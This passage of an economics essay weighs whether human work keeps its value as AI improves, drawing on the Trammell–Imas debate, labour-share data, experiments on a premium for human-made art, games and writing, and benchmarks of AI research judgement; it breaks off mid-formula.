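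The story shows that new goods can keep spending away from a scarce human service for a very long time, but not that they keep it away from human work in general, because people made the cars and phones. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, use a model in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods to explain why labour has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. Trammell wouldn't dispute this history, but he thinks labour's share stayed high because people were necessary for production, and his forecast concerns a time when machines can also make whatever new goods come next.

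He uses Coca-Cola to show what happens to a product protected only by its identity. The company controls how much Coke it sells, much as a union of every worker in the country might control the supply of labour. If 7Up had been the only other soda, Americans would have had their fill of 7Up as they got richer, and Coke's share of spending would have risen. Instead, rivals kept developing new drinks. Americans now buy several times as much soda per head as a century ago, but Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%.

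Oil's share of GDP rose as production grew a thousandfold, because people kept finding new uses for it. It was once only a lamp fuel, but later it powered cars and jets and was made into plastic. Trammell expects machines with superhuman intelligence to be more versatile than any earlier product.

### What happened to the labour share as Americans got richer

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether technology outweighs a taste for labour-intensive goods. Hubmer matched surveys of household spending to tables showing how much of each good's price goes to workers, including those at its suppliers, and found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. An earlier draft (Hubmer, 2018) estimates that the share of spending that ends up as pay is 6 to 8 percentage points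 higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th.

Economic growth should therefore have raised labour's share, but that share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. In the 2018 draft, Hubmer uses a model to split the change into three parts.

| Change in labour's share, percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Richer buyers choose more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
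| Producers replace workers with cheaper equipment | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switch to goods that cheaper equipment makes cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 |

For three decades the two main forces roughly cancelled each other out. Then the price of equipment began to fall faster, and technology had the larger effect. The figures for the earlier period are less certain, because detailed data on individual goods start only in 1982 and Hubmer assumes that buyers and producers responded to prices and incomes the same way before then as they did afterward.

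Trammell and Imas both cite the study. Imas concludes from it that growth can push demand towards labour-intensive work even while labour's overall share declines, which is all his claim requires. Trammell concludes that technology has already outweighed the taste for human work. He thinks new products caused much of the decline, since each of the 362 goods in the study is a changing collection of varieties, and the newer ones tend to need fewer workers. Hubmer's model has no new varieties, however, and in it the decline comes from cheaper equipment. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. The difference matters for the forecast because Trammell thinks that without new inventions, more machines would have lowered the share of income going to their owners.

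Hubmer's numbers don't measure a preference for work done by people either. Haircuts count as labour-intensive because no machine cuts hair well, so rich households' taste for labour-intensive goods and services might partly disappear once machines can provide them.

### Whether today's rich are a guide

Imas thinks we can see how a richer society would spend by looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes, commission art and have people prepare their food by hand. Fortune (2026) summarizes his view as a forecast that the middle class will spend in the future as the wealthy do today.

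Trammell objected in a comment under Imas's essay. At any moment, he wrote, the rich spend more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. Yet we are hundreds of times richer than people were then, and we still spend almost nothing on human performers. He compared an American with $40,000 to somebody with 40 times the average income in medieval England. We could learn little about the American's spending on the human touch from the medieval lord's, because so many goods have appeared since. By the same reasoning, a future middle class with a billionaire's buying power might buy things that today's billionaires can't get.

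Imas replied that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, are choosing between handmade goods and cheap automated ones, and they still lean towards human services. He also repeated that performers are the wrong measure of the relational sector. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share may have risen a great deal and could keep rising, but he didn't think this helped Imas's argument about billionaires.

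Trammell has the better argument on that narrower point. A comparison of rich and poor households in one year holds the range of goods fixed, so it can't measure what new goods will do. Hubmer's figures show that the pattern across households can differ from the trend over time. Richer households bought more labour-intensive things throughout, yet labour's share fell by 6.6 points between 1950 and 2007. Still, workers received most income even after that fall. Imas claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, and nothing in the American record so far contradicts him.

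### Who owns the machines

Consumption is also a small part of what billionaires do with their money. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres. Patel imagined machines building factories and doing research for one another in a closed loop, with no money going to human services. Workers would then depend on what the machines' owners chose to spend on them.

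Suppose two people each own half of all machines, which earn 10% a year. One spends 8% of her wealth each year, the other spends 1%, and both reinvest the rest of their income. Half of each owner's spending goes to human services. At the start, human workers receive 22.5% of the owners' combined income. After 50 years, the owner who spends less has about 97% of the machines, and human workers receive about 6% of the combined income, even though neither owner's tastes have changed.

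Trammell made the general point in the interview that if some people never get enough of what wealth can do, they will save more than everyone else, and in the long run nearly all spending will be theirs. He and Patel think this hasn't happened yet because heirs have squandered fortunes, foundations have given them away, and families couldn't easily own a slice of the whole economy until index funds appeared. Much longer lives, or trusts instructed to keep accumulating wealth, could remove those obstacles.

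Imas answered that most rich people want admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. He also expects owners to spend more once the returns on investment fall. Patel doubted that returns would fall while the economy was growing explosively. Trammell pointed out that they could, because if every robot can turn into a hundred by next year, the price of robots may fall just as fast, and an owner who waits may be able to buy no more ballet tickets than before. That gives anyone who likes ballet little reason to keep saving, but an owner who mostly wants more robots would still have reason to save. Imas said he had no answer to the case in which wealth is so concentrated that a few such owners are enough to draw spending away from human work.

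Policy on who owns the machines would matter a great deal, because broad ownership would leave more of the spending to people with ordinary tastes. Imas sees no reason to expect AI systems to prefer dealing with humans if they came to own property.

### Whether people are like products

Trammell relies heavily on analogies between people and products, and some of them are weak. Human work is more like the whole category of drinks than a single brand such as Coca-Cola Original. People can drop old services and invent new ones, as the Coca-Cola Company did when it added other drinks. He also compares the Mona Lisa, worth perhaps $900 million, with the film of *The Da Vinci Code*, which grossed about $1.2 billion in today's money. But hundreds of people made the film, so the comparison is between two kinds of human work.

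Many brands can satisfy a customer who wants a cold, sweet drink, so Coke's identity was a weak defence. But somebody who wants a friend's advice or a priest's blessing may not regard anything else as the same sort of thing. Trammell replies that a new product can take an old one's customers without resembling it. Film didn't reproduce live theatre, and people now spend much more on films than on plays.

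Chess is the best counterexample to his view, and he raises it himself. Machines have long played far better than any person, yet people spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching machines. He also finds it hard to imagine people spending more to watch machines play football than to watch humans. So people can be willing to pay for a human performer even when a machine is clearly better, and he accepts that there might be no amount of money that could produce a machine entertainer whom people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

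Chess is a poor guide to most jobs, however. People watch human chess to see a person attempt something difficult, which is rarely why patients choose a nurse. Chess also supports very few players, because millions can watch the same game. Its main competitors are films, games and other things people do in the evening. Even if people always preferred human chess to machine chess, both could lose ground to these.

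Trammell counts nursing, teaching and haircuts among the few exceptions to his rule, because substitutes have hardly reduced the need for people to provide them. He thinks this is mainly because human minds and hands were far more capable than any alternative. Imas thinks customers also wanted a person to do the work. Past spending can't separate the two explanations, since no machine could do the work. Even for American computers and electronics, Trammell told Patel, about half of the price still goes to labour, counting every stage of the supply chain.

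## Whether buyers pay more for the human as such

Experiments can show whether buyers want a person when a machine could do the work, which past spending cannot show. Researchers give everyone the same picture or story, tell half that a person made it and half that an AI did, and compare the responses. The difference is the human premium, the extra amount people pay, or the higher rating they give, because they believe a human made or provided something. Imas's forecast depends on such a premium. In a conversation on empiricrafting, the site of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, he spoke of "human-valued goods", whose value is that a human made them, and said they could become most of the economy.

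The premium determines how much more than a machine a person can charge. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10 for a machine-made print and up to $14 for the same print by a human artist. If machine-made prints sell for $1, the artist can charge at most $5, because at any higher price the buyer does better with the machine's print. The machine's price still limits the artist's price, as in Restrepo's theory, but the limit is $4 higher than it would be without the premium. If buyers preferred the machine's print, the artist would have to charge less than $1.

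### What labels do to ratings

People usually rate work higher when it is credited to a human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting or piece of music less when its label named an AI as the maker. Participants also found paintings with such labels less beautiful and less profound, and trusted news headlines less when they were labelled as AI-made.

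For their paper *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, researchers at Columbia Business School used 14 obscure works by famous artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, and 14 AI imitations of their styles. They first checked that people couldn't tell them apart. In one exercise, participants valued art 62% less when it had an AI label. The human label raised a work's value only when AI-labelled work was there for comparison. People marked a work down even when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

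The effect has lasted as the technology has improved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that readers rate creative writing lower whenever they believe that an AI wrote it or helped to write it, and that the penalty persisted through several attempts to reduce it. Some of the effect seems to be emotional. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes five studies, in settings including art museums and a corporate lobby, in which people felt less awe at a painting or poem if they thought an AI had made it.

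There is some disagreement about whether people dislike machines or favour humans. Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, whose work MIT Sloan summarises, found that people rated content higher when they knew a person had made it, but did not mark it down when they knew AI had made it. The distinction matters little to a human seller, who benefits from the gap in ratings either way.

### What labels do to payments

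A higher rating for human work doesn't show that people would give up time or money for it, and Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, pointed out that earlier studies of creative work had not tested this. They gave 654 Americans a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and the first part of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 wrote the story in Brown's style. Half the readers believed Brown wrote it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT did.

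The story broke off midway. Each reader then named the most they would pay from a 50-cent bonus to finish it, and the most minutes they would spend typing out a text to do so. A computer drew a price at random, and readers whose maximum was at least that high paid it and read on. Nobody could gain by naming a false maximum, because it decided only whether they bought the rest of the story, not what they paid.

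Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people). They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less deserving of publication. But they offered only 0.2 cents less for the ending, out of about 18 cents, and 0.04 minutes less typing. Neither difference was statistically significant. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even in this group, those who thought ChatGPT had written the story rated it half a standard deviation lower but offered about as much as those who thought Brown had written it.

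The lower ratings may still have been sincere. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would cut offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. The experiment was probably too small to detect that, though it was large enough to detect a gap close to 62%. Readers also decided in private, halfway through the story. They might have chosen differently about whether to start an AI-written book, or about a book they meant to display.

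### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which people competed with an AI for customers. They tested whether human work might survive because people have better taste, and so design things other people like more, or because customers want a human to be involved. They found no evidence for either.

In the first of three studies, 296 Americans each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game each time. They could play each version before asking for more changes. Then, as customers, they each named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain one it came from. The random-price rule applied again, and the designer received the amount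 the customer named.

The market also included games that an AI had designed alone. For each of these, a language model wrote a single message describing an improved game, and the same coding agent built it. The model could not play the game or revise it. In the second study, 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, designed games. In the third, 549 people only bought games. Altogether the market had 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 games.

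In the first study, customers would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. The AI also outperformed the professionals, by 0.16 standard deviations. Customers in the third study found the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative than those of either amateurs or professionals. Before seeing what the AI could do, amateurs had predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before they had played it.

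Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI did better partly because it had more ideas. Its single message about a game averaged 235 words, while all of a professional's messages about a game averaged 89 words in total and an amateur's averaged 60. Thinking of ideas and judging them takes a person effort, but takes a language model almost none. Designers who had watched the AI at work made more creative games afterwards, but these still sold for less than the AI's. Even the best designers did not outdo the AI, whose games were ahead at every level of the market except the very bottom, where hardly anyone would pay for either kind.

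To test for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and did not tell others. If customers wanted a human to be involved, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who were told.

| How much more customers would pay for AI-designed games | Designer hidden | Designer named |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents |
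| All studies together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents |

The lead shrank in the first study, but chance could easily explain a change of that size, and the third study showed no such pattern. Customers in the third study who had to guess put the chance that a human had designed the game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. The labels therefore gave customers a lot of information, and customers correctly remembered what the label had said 93% of the time. Learning that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

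The combined estimate of the human premium is 0.8 cents, with a margin of error of about 6 cents in either direction, so the premium could still be almost a fifth of the price of a human-designed game. A premium that large would be just about enough to cancel the AI's lead and let a human designer charge the same as the machine.

These results may not generalise widely, because the games lasted about a minute and cost less than a dollar, and designers spent minutes on them rather than weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the results to apply to the mid-level creative work that employs many people, but are less sure about music or books, where a few stars earn most of the money. The human designers also used an AI, and the label said so. The experiment therefore compared an AI working alone with a person directing an AI, and a customer who values human craft may not see much difference between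 them.

More than 80% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and 92% would have paid for the chance to make one. People may keep designing games for pleasure even if nobody pays them to.

### Prints that nobody else can have

Imas has measured a preference for exclusive goods, which is different from a preference for human work. In experiments, he and Kristof Madarasz offered people a product and told some of them that a random group of participants would have no chance to get it. This roughly doubled willingness to pay for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it wasn't a sign of quality. Imas uses the result to support his view that the desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy, but a machine-made product could also be exclusive if its maker limited the supply.

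Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked whether exclusivity is worth more when the maker is human. People bid for physical art prints whose descriptions mentioned different amounts of AI involvement. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks this is because people see anything AI has helped to make as reproducible, however many copies are said to exist.

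The 44% and 21% measure how much exclusivity adds to what people would pay for each kind of print, so they don't show which kind people would pay more for. Suppose people would pay $10 for one of many copies of a human-made print, and therefore $14.40 for a unique one. If they would also pay $10 for one of many copies of an AI-made print, they would pay $12.10 for a unique one, and the human premium would be $2.30. If they liked the AI's pictures better and would pay $12 for a copy, they would pay $14.52 for a unique one, slightly more than for the human's.

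A 44% higher price would not provide much of a living either. An artist who sells 20 copies of a design at $10 earns $200, while one who sells a single copy at the higher price earns $14.40. Artists can live on exclusive work only if some buyers will pay many times the ordinary price. Some collectors do, but that market is likely to favour famous artists.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work. The question was yes or no and named no price. Abel and Johnson's readers show that such answers can be a poor guide to what people pay, and sales data seem to support this. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an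 online image marketplace that had required sellers to label AI-made images since December 2022. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that their results suggest AI images are substitutes for human ones, even though, as he put it, society believes that human art is somehow better.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the print experiment made bids too. A print also differs from a game or the end of a story because its owner keeps it, and may hang it on a wall for years and tell visitors who made it. Before generative AI, marketing researchers had found that people value handmade goods more highly, and Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported in 2021 that the preference for human over robotic labour is stronger when people buy things for what they symbolise. That would explain why a buyer might care who made a wedding ring but not who made a phone charger. Many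 of the jobs Imas has in mind, such as serving coffee, produce nothing for the customer to keep.

Even for keepsakes, buyers don't always favor human work. *The Creativity of AI* describes an experiment in which researchers commissioned drawings from people, had an image generator produce its own versions, and auctioned both. Participants rated the AI's versions as more creative and bid more for them when the subject was a landscape. Because the drawings differed, the experiment shows that a better-looking picture can outweigh any premium for human work, but it doesn't rule out such a premium.

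*Valuing AI Art* (2026), a study plan registered in June, describes a cleaner test. Bidders get £12 each and compete for art prints or mugs printed with haiku, knowing whether a person or an AI made the work. The researchers choose human and AI works that, without labels, people can't tell apart and would pay similar amounts for, so a difference in bids should mostly reflect how people feel about the maker.

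*The Contamination Problem* (Wang, 2026) describes a University of Chicago study in which people bid real money for prints made entirely by a human, with 1% AI assistance or with 30%. The 1% assistance lowered bids almost as much as the 30%. This is weak evidence because it comes from podcast notes, which don't name the study, though it sounds like Imas and Mandel's. If the result is right, it could explain why the game designers earned no premium, since their label told customers that they had worked with an AI.

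If buyers paid extra only for work that no AI has touched, that would be bad news for most workers. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a finding that 40% of American workers used AI on the job in 2025, twice as many as in 2023. Fewer and fewer people would be able to offer such work, and those who did would have to give up tools that make their competitors faster.

The answer also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports one experiment in which 250 people rated art on a scale and another in which 102 people had to choose between two works. Only the forced choice revealed a reliable preference for human art. A buyer who compares products before paying is closer to the second situation. But the customers for games usually saw both kinds too, and they still preferred the AI's when they knew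 which was which.

### Services, and what people want to keep human

All these experiments concern things that buyers can enjoy without meeting the maker, so they provide little evidence about nurses or teachers, whose attention is part of the service. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that getting to know a producer might create a preference for human work that a label does not. Experiments on empathy and therapy test this more directly, though what people say they want is a useful starting point.

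Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered one task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and creative work, and said how much of it they would want an AI agent to do. They were most willing to hand over communication and travel, and least willing to hand over mental health, physical health and professional work. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say.

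The areas people most want to keep human include much of the care work in Imas's relational sector, which is encouraging for his view. But the survey asked about tasks rather than purchases, and someone who doesn't want an AI to handle their emotional distress may not want to pay a therapist $150 an hour either. People who expected to save money by using an AI were also more willing to let it do the task. Some of the reluctance has nothing to do with other people's jobs. Respondents wanted less automation of activities that they thought it would make less fulfilling for themselves, and someone who enjoys writing their own letters wouldn't pay a secretary to write them.

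### When buyers cannot tell who made it

A human premium helps human sellers only if buyers can tell who made the product. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran an online test, the AI Art Turing Test, in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures and said which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both AI-made.

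Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people tend to think the pictures they like were made by humans. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, 77% believed it was human-made, compared with 55% of everyone else who judged those pictures. The gap was still 22 percentage points after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones.

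Believing a person made a picture may lead people to like it more, as the label experiments suggest. Liking it may also persuade them that a person made it, since they think only a person could have moved them. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate these two effects, but a poetry experiment suggests that liking a work does affect who people think made it. In that experiment, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say the author was human. They also rated the AI's poems higher on average than the human ones.

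People who prefer human art may end up buying AI art without knowing it. Those with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the highest opinion. But when they did, they were more likely to think a human had made it. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they thought was made by a human. A seller who hides AI's role in making a picture can therefore collect the premium that buyers meant to pay for human work.

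Suppose again that buyers would pay $10 for a print they know an AI made and $14 for one they know a person made. Without reliable labels, they would pay $10 plus $4 times the chance that a person made it. If half of the prints on sale are human-made, buyers would pay $12 for any print, so human artists lose $2 of their premium on each print and sellers of machine-made prints gain $2. Artists have higher costs, so some will leave the market. If only a tenth of the prints are then human-made, buyers would pay $10.40 for any print, which leaves artists only $0.40 of the $4 premium, although buyers' tastes have not changed.

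Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-written text. Readers use these books less than others, but most of the difference is due to which authors use AI, so it is poor evidence that readers would pay more for a book because a human wrote it.

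Suspicion can also hurt people who do the work themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites research showing that readers distrust AI-written text mainly where they believe some of the content is human-written and some is not. Amazon sells both, so readers there can suspect any book. Sellers of AI work have little reason to disclose it, since the paper also cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it.

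Human makers can try to prove their part in the work. The people Sultana and colleagues surveyed named videos of the creative process more often than any other sign of human effort. But signs of effort also improved their opinion of AI-made work, so a machine's owner could use the same method. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation. Certification would make sense for expensive things, but not for a print that sells for $4 more because a person made it, if the inspection costs $50.

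Customers can see that a person is cutting their hair, performing at a concert or nursing them at home, so they don't need a certificate that the work is human. But clients of a therapist or tutor who works by text message have to trust that a person is replying.

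## Judgement and responsibility in expert work

People usually hire a tax adviser to get the return right and to have someone to hold responsible if it is wrong. Some art buyers pay more for a work because a human made it, but that premium is probably small in most expert work, so demand for experts must have other sources. People may judge better than machines. Machines may also need human judgement to complete their work, in which case cheaper machines would make experts more valuable. Or a law, an insurer or a client may require a person to be responsible for the result. Better machines could end the need for human judgement, but legal requirements would remain until legislators changed them.

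### Why cheap prediction can raise the value of judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made the best-known case for human judgement in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They split a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgement, which determines how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that AI lowers the price of prediction, which should raise demand for judgement, because people want more of a good when the things they use with it get cheaper.

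A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs to estimate the chance of cancer and judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose one doctor thinks missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so she orders one whenever the chance of cancer is above about 2%. A colleague thinks it is 10 times as bad and waits for a chance above 9%. If all they know is that 1% of such patients have cancer, neither orders a biopsy and their disagreement has no effect. Now suppose a machine estimates each patient's own risk, which ranges from almost nothing to 90%. The doctors will then make different decisions for every patient whose risk is between 2% and 9%, so it matters much more whose judgement the hospital follows.

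But a machine can predict judgements too. After seeing a few thousand of the first doctor's decisions, it could work out the factor of 50 and apply it to every later patient. The hospital would still rely on that doctor's view of cancer and biopsies, but would need it only once instead of thirty times a day. Human judgement stays in daily demand only where cases are too unusual for past decisions to guide the choice, or where values differ from person to person. In the biopsy example, the values that differ most may be the patients', and patients can say how much they fear the procedure without any medical training.

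### What happens as machines take over a job task by task

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a similar argument about whole jobs in *O-Ring Automation*. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory, one bad step can ruin a product, so output depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. In the version Imas sets out, the quality of a task done by hand equals the worker's time on it multiplied by their productivity.

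Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has four units of effective time, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. Working by hand, the worker gives each task one unit of time, so each has a quality of 1 and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines take over two of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can give two units of time to each of the others and do them twice as well. Output becomes θ × θ × 2 × 2 = 4θ², which is above 1 whenever θ is above 0.5. Machines that do their tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker did can therefore raise output.

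| Tasks automated | Output | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.37θ | 1.19 | 2.37 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4θ² | 1 | 4 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 4θ³ | 0.5 | 4 | 108 | 256 |
| 4 | θ⁴ | 0.06 | 1 | 81 | 256 |

Automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks at once. With machines of quality 1, automating one task adds 1.37 to output, and automating a second adds another 1.63. If a unit of output sells for $1 and each machine rents for $1.45, one machine loses money, but two together make a profit of 10 cents. A firm might therefore automate nothing for years while machines get steadily cheaper, then automate half a job at once. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this.

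The worker's gains end when a machine can do the last task well enough. Suppose a job has four tasks, and machines do three and could do the fourth equally well. Let θ be the quality of a machine's work relative to that of a worker who splits the day among all four tasks. A worker who spends all day on the fourth task does it four times as well, so the firm produces 4θ³ with the worker and θ⁴ without. The firm would pay at most the difference plus the rent of a fourth machine to keep the worker. If output sells for $1 a unit, the difference is $3 when θ is 1, $27 when θ is 3, and zero when θ reaches 4. From then on, the worker's labor is worth no more than the machine's rent, as in Restrepo's theory. Pay could therefore rise for a long time as machines improve, and then collapse without any sudden jump in what they can do.

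Imas adds that firms have a stronger incentive to automate the last task than any earlier one. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task while 19 others still need a person, it keeps paying the salary. If that task is the only one left, the firm also saves the salary. One reader of his essay concluded that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

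We also can't infer how many workers will remain from the high pay of those who do. With two tasks automated at quality 1, each worker produces four times as much. If the machines cost almost nothing and the product elasticity is 0.8, Bessen's rule implies that employment falls by 24%.

Firms may even hand over to AI decisions that people make better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a step in a job is more likely to go to AI if AI already does the steps next to it, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Passing work back and forth between people and AI takes time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to read a file before making a two-minute decision, and an AI that has already read it would decide only slightly worse, the firm may let the AI decide.

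*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* gives a reason why experts' pay might hold up while machines take their routine work. In its model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an hour of a surgeon's paperwork costs as much as an hour of surgery. Hospitals accept the expense because anyone who took over the paperwork would first have to reconstruct what the surgeon had done. Automating the surgery would lower the surgeon's hourly pay, but automating the paperwork would not.

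### Whether people still judge better

Researchers have closely tested machine judgement in research itself, where they call it taste, meaning the ability to pick problems worth solving, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The same coding agent wrote and ran all the experiments, so no model could score higher by writing better code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

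Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months.

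The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an element that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of them combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% modified a method.

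Everyone in that test had a clear score to aim for, which experts often lack in their work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a judgement that has no score, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 68% afterwards for the preferences they felt strongly about. It rose to 77% when the study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were at least two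 points apart on a five-point scale. On those pairs the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were within the range that guessing could produce.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored close to chance. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 60% and 77% is probably real. Part of that gap may come from the study's design, since only the researchers could discuss the proposals with a colleague. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

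By contrast, AI agents in a separate Anthropic study did work with measurable results. They looked for ways to reduce deception and nine other faults in language models, and their best method for reducing deception beat the ideas of experienced researchers. Tests measured their progress, so nobody had to decide whose opinion was right.

The same division appears within a single task in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to his. They judged those models' questions much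 less valuable than Snyder's, however. Hall and Myers suggest that a good question might be a relational good in Imas's sense, something people value because a person produced it. That seems unlikely to explain the result, since the graders didn't know who had written what. It is more informative that the human graders did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were good.

Several results suggest that machines are worse at choosing work than at carrying it out. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a new paper and propose five cheap follow-up experiments, and found no evidence that an agent's top pick was better than the first one it wrote. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals fell well short, mainly because the models found the right directions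 but not the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. But this measure rewards similarity to what people did, so a better idea that nobody had would count against the machine.

Models still have trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to see what the user wanted. If that is right, the model lacks something close to what *Prediction Machines* calls judgement, the ability to know which outcome is worth having.

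People therefore keep an advantage where nobody can score the answer. They don't have that advantage everywhere. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, where customers' payments were the score, human game designers showed no better taste than an AI. The advantage may also be hard to sell. If experts agree little more often than chance before they confer, a client can't easily tell good judgement from bad and may be paying mostly for the expert's reputation.

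### Experts who make other people more productive

Tests of individuals can miss what some experts contribute. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an invented economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, the writers score the reverse, and the coordinators score 1 at both. The coordinators come last on any test of individual skill, and they would earn 0.70 working alone.

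They are worth much more in a firm. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members lose more time and information in dealing with one another. The size at which output per worker peaks is

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1,

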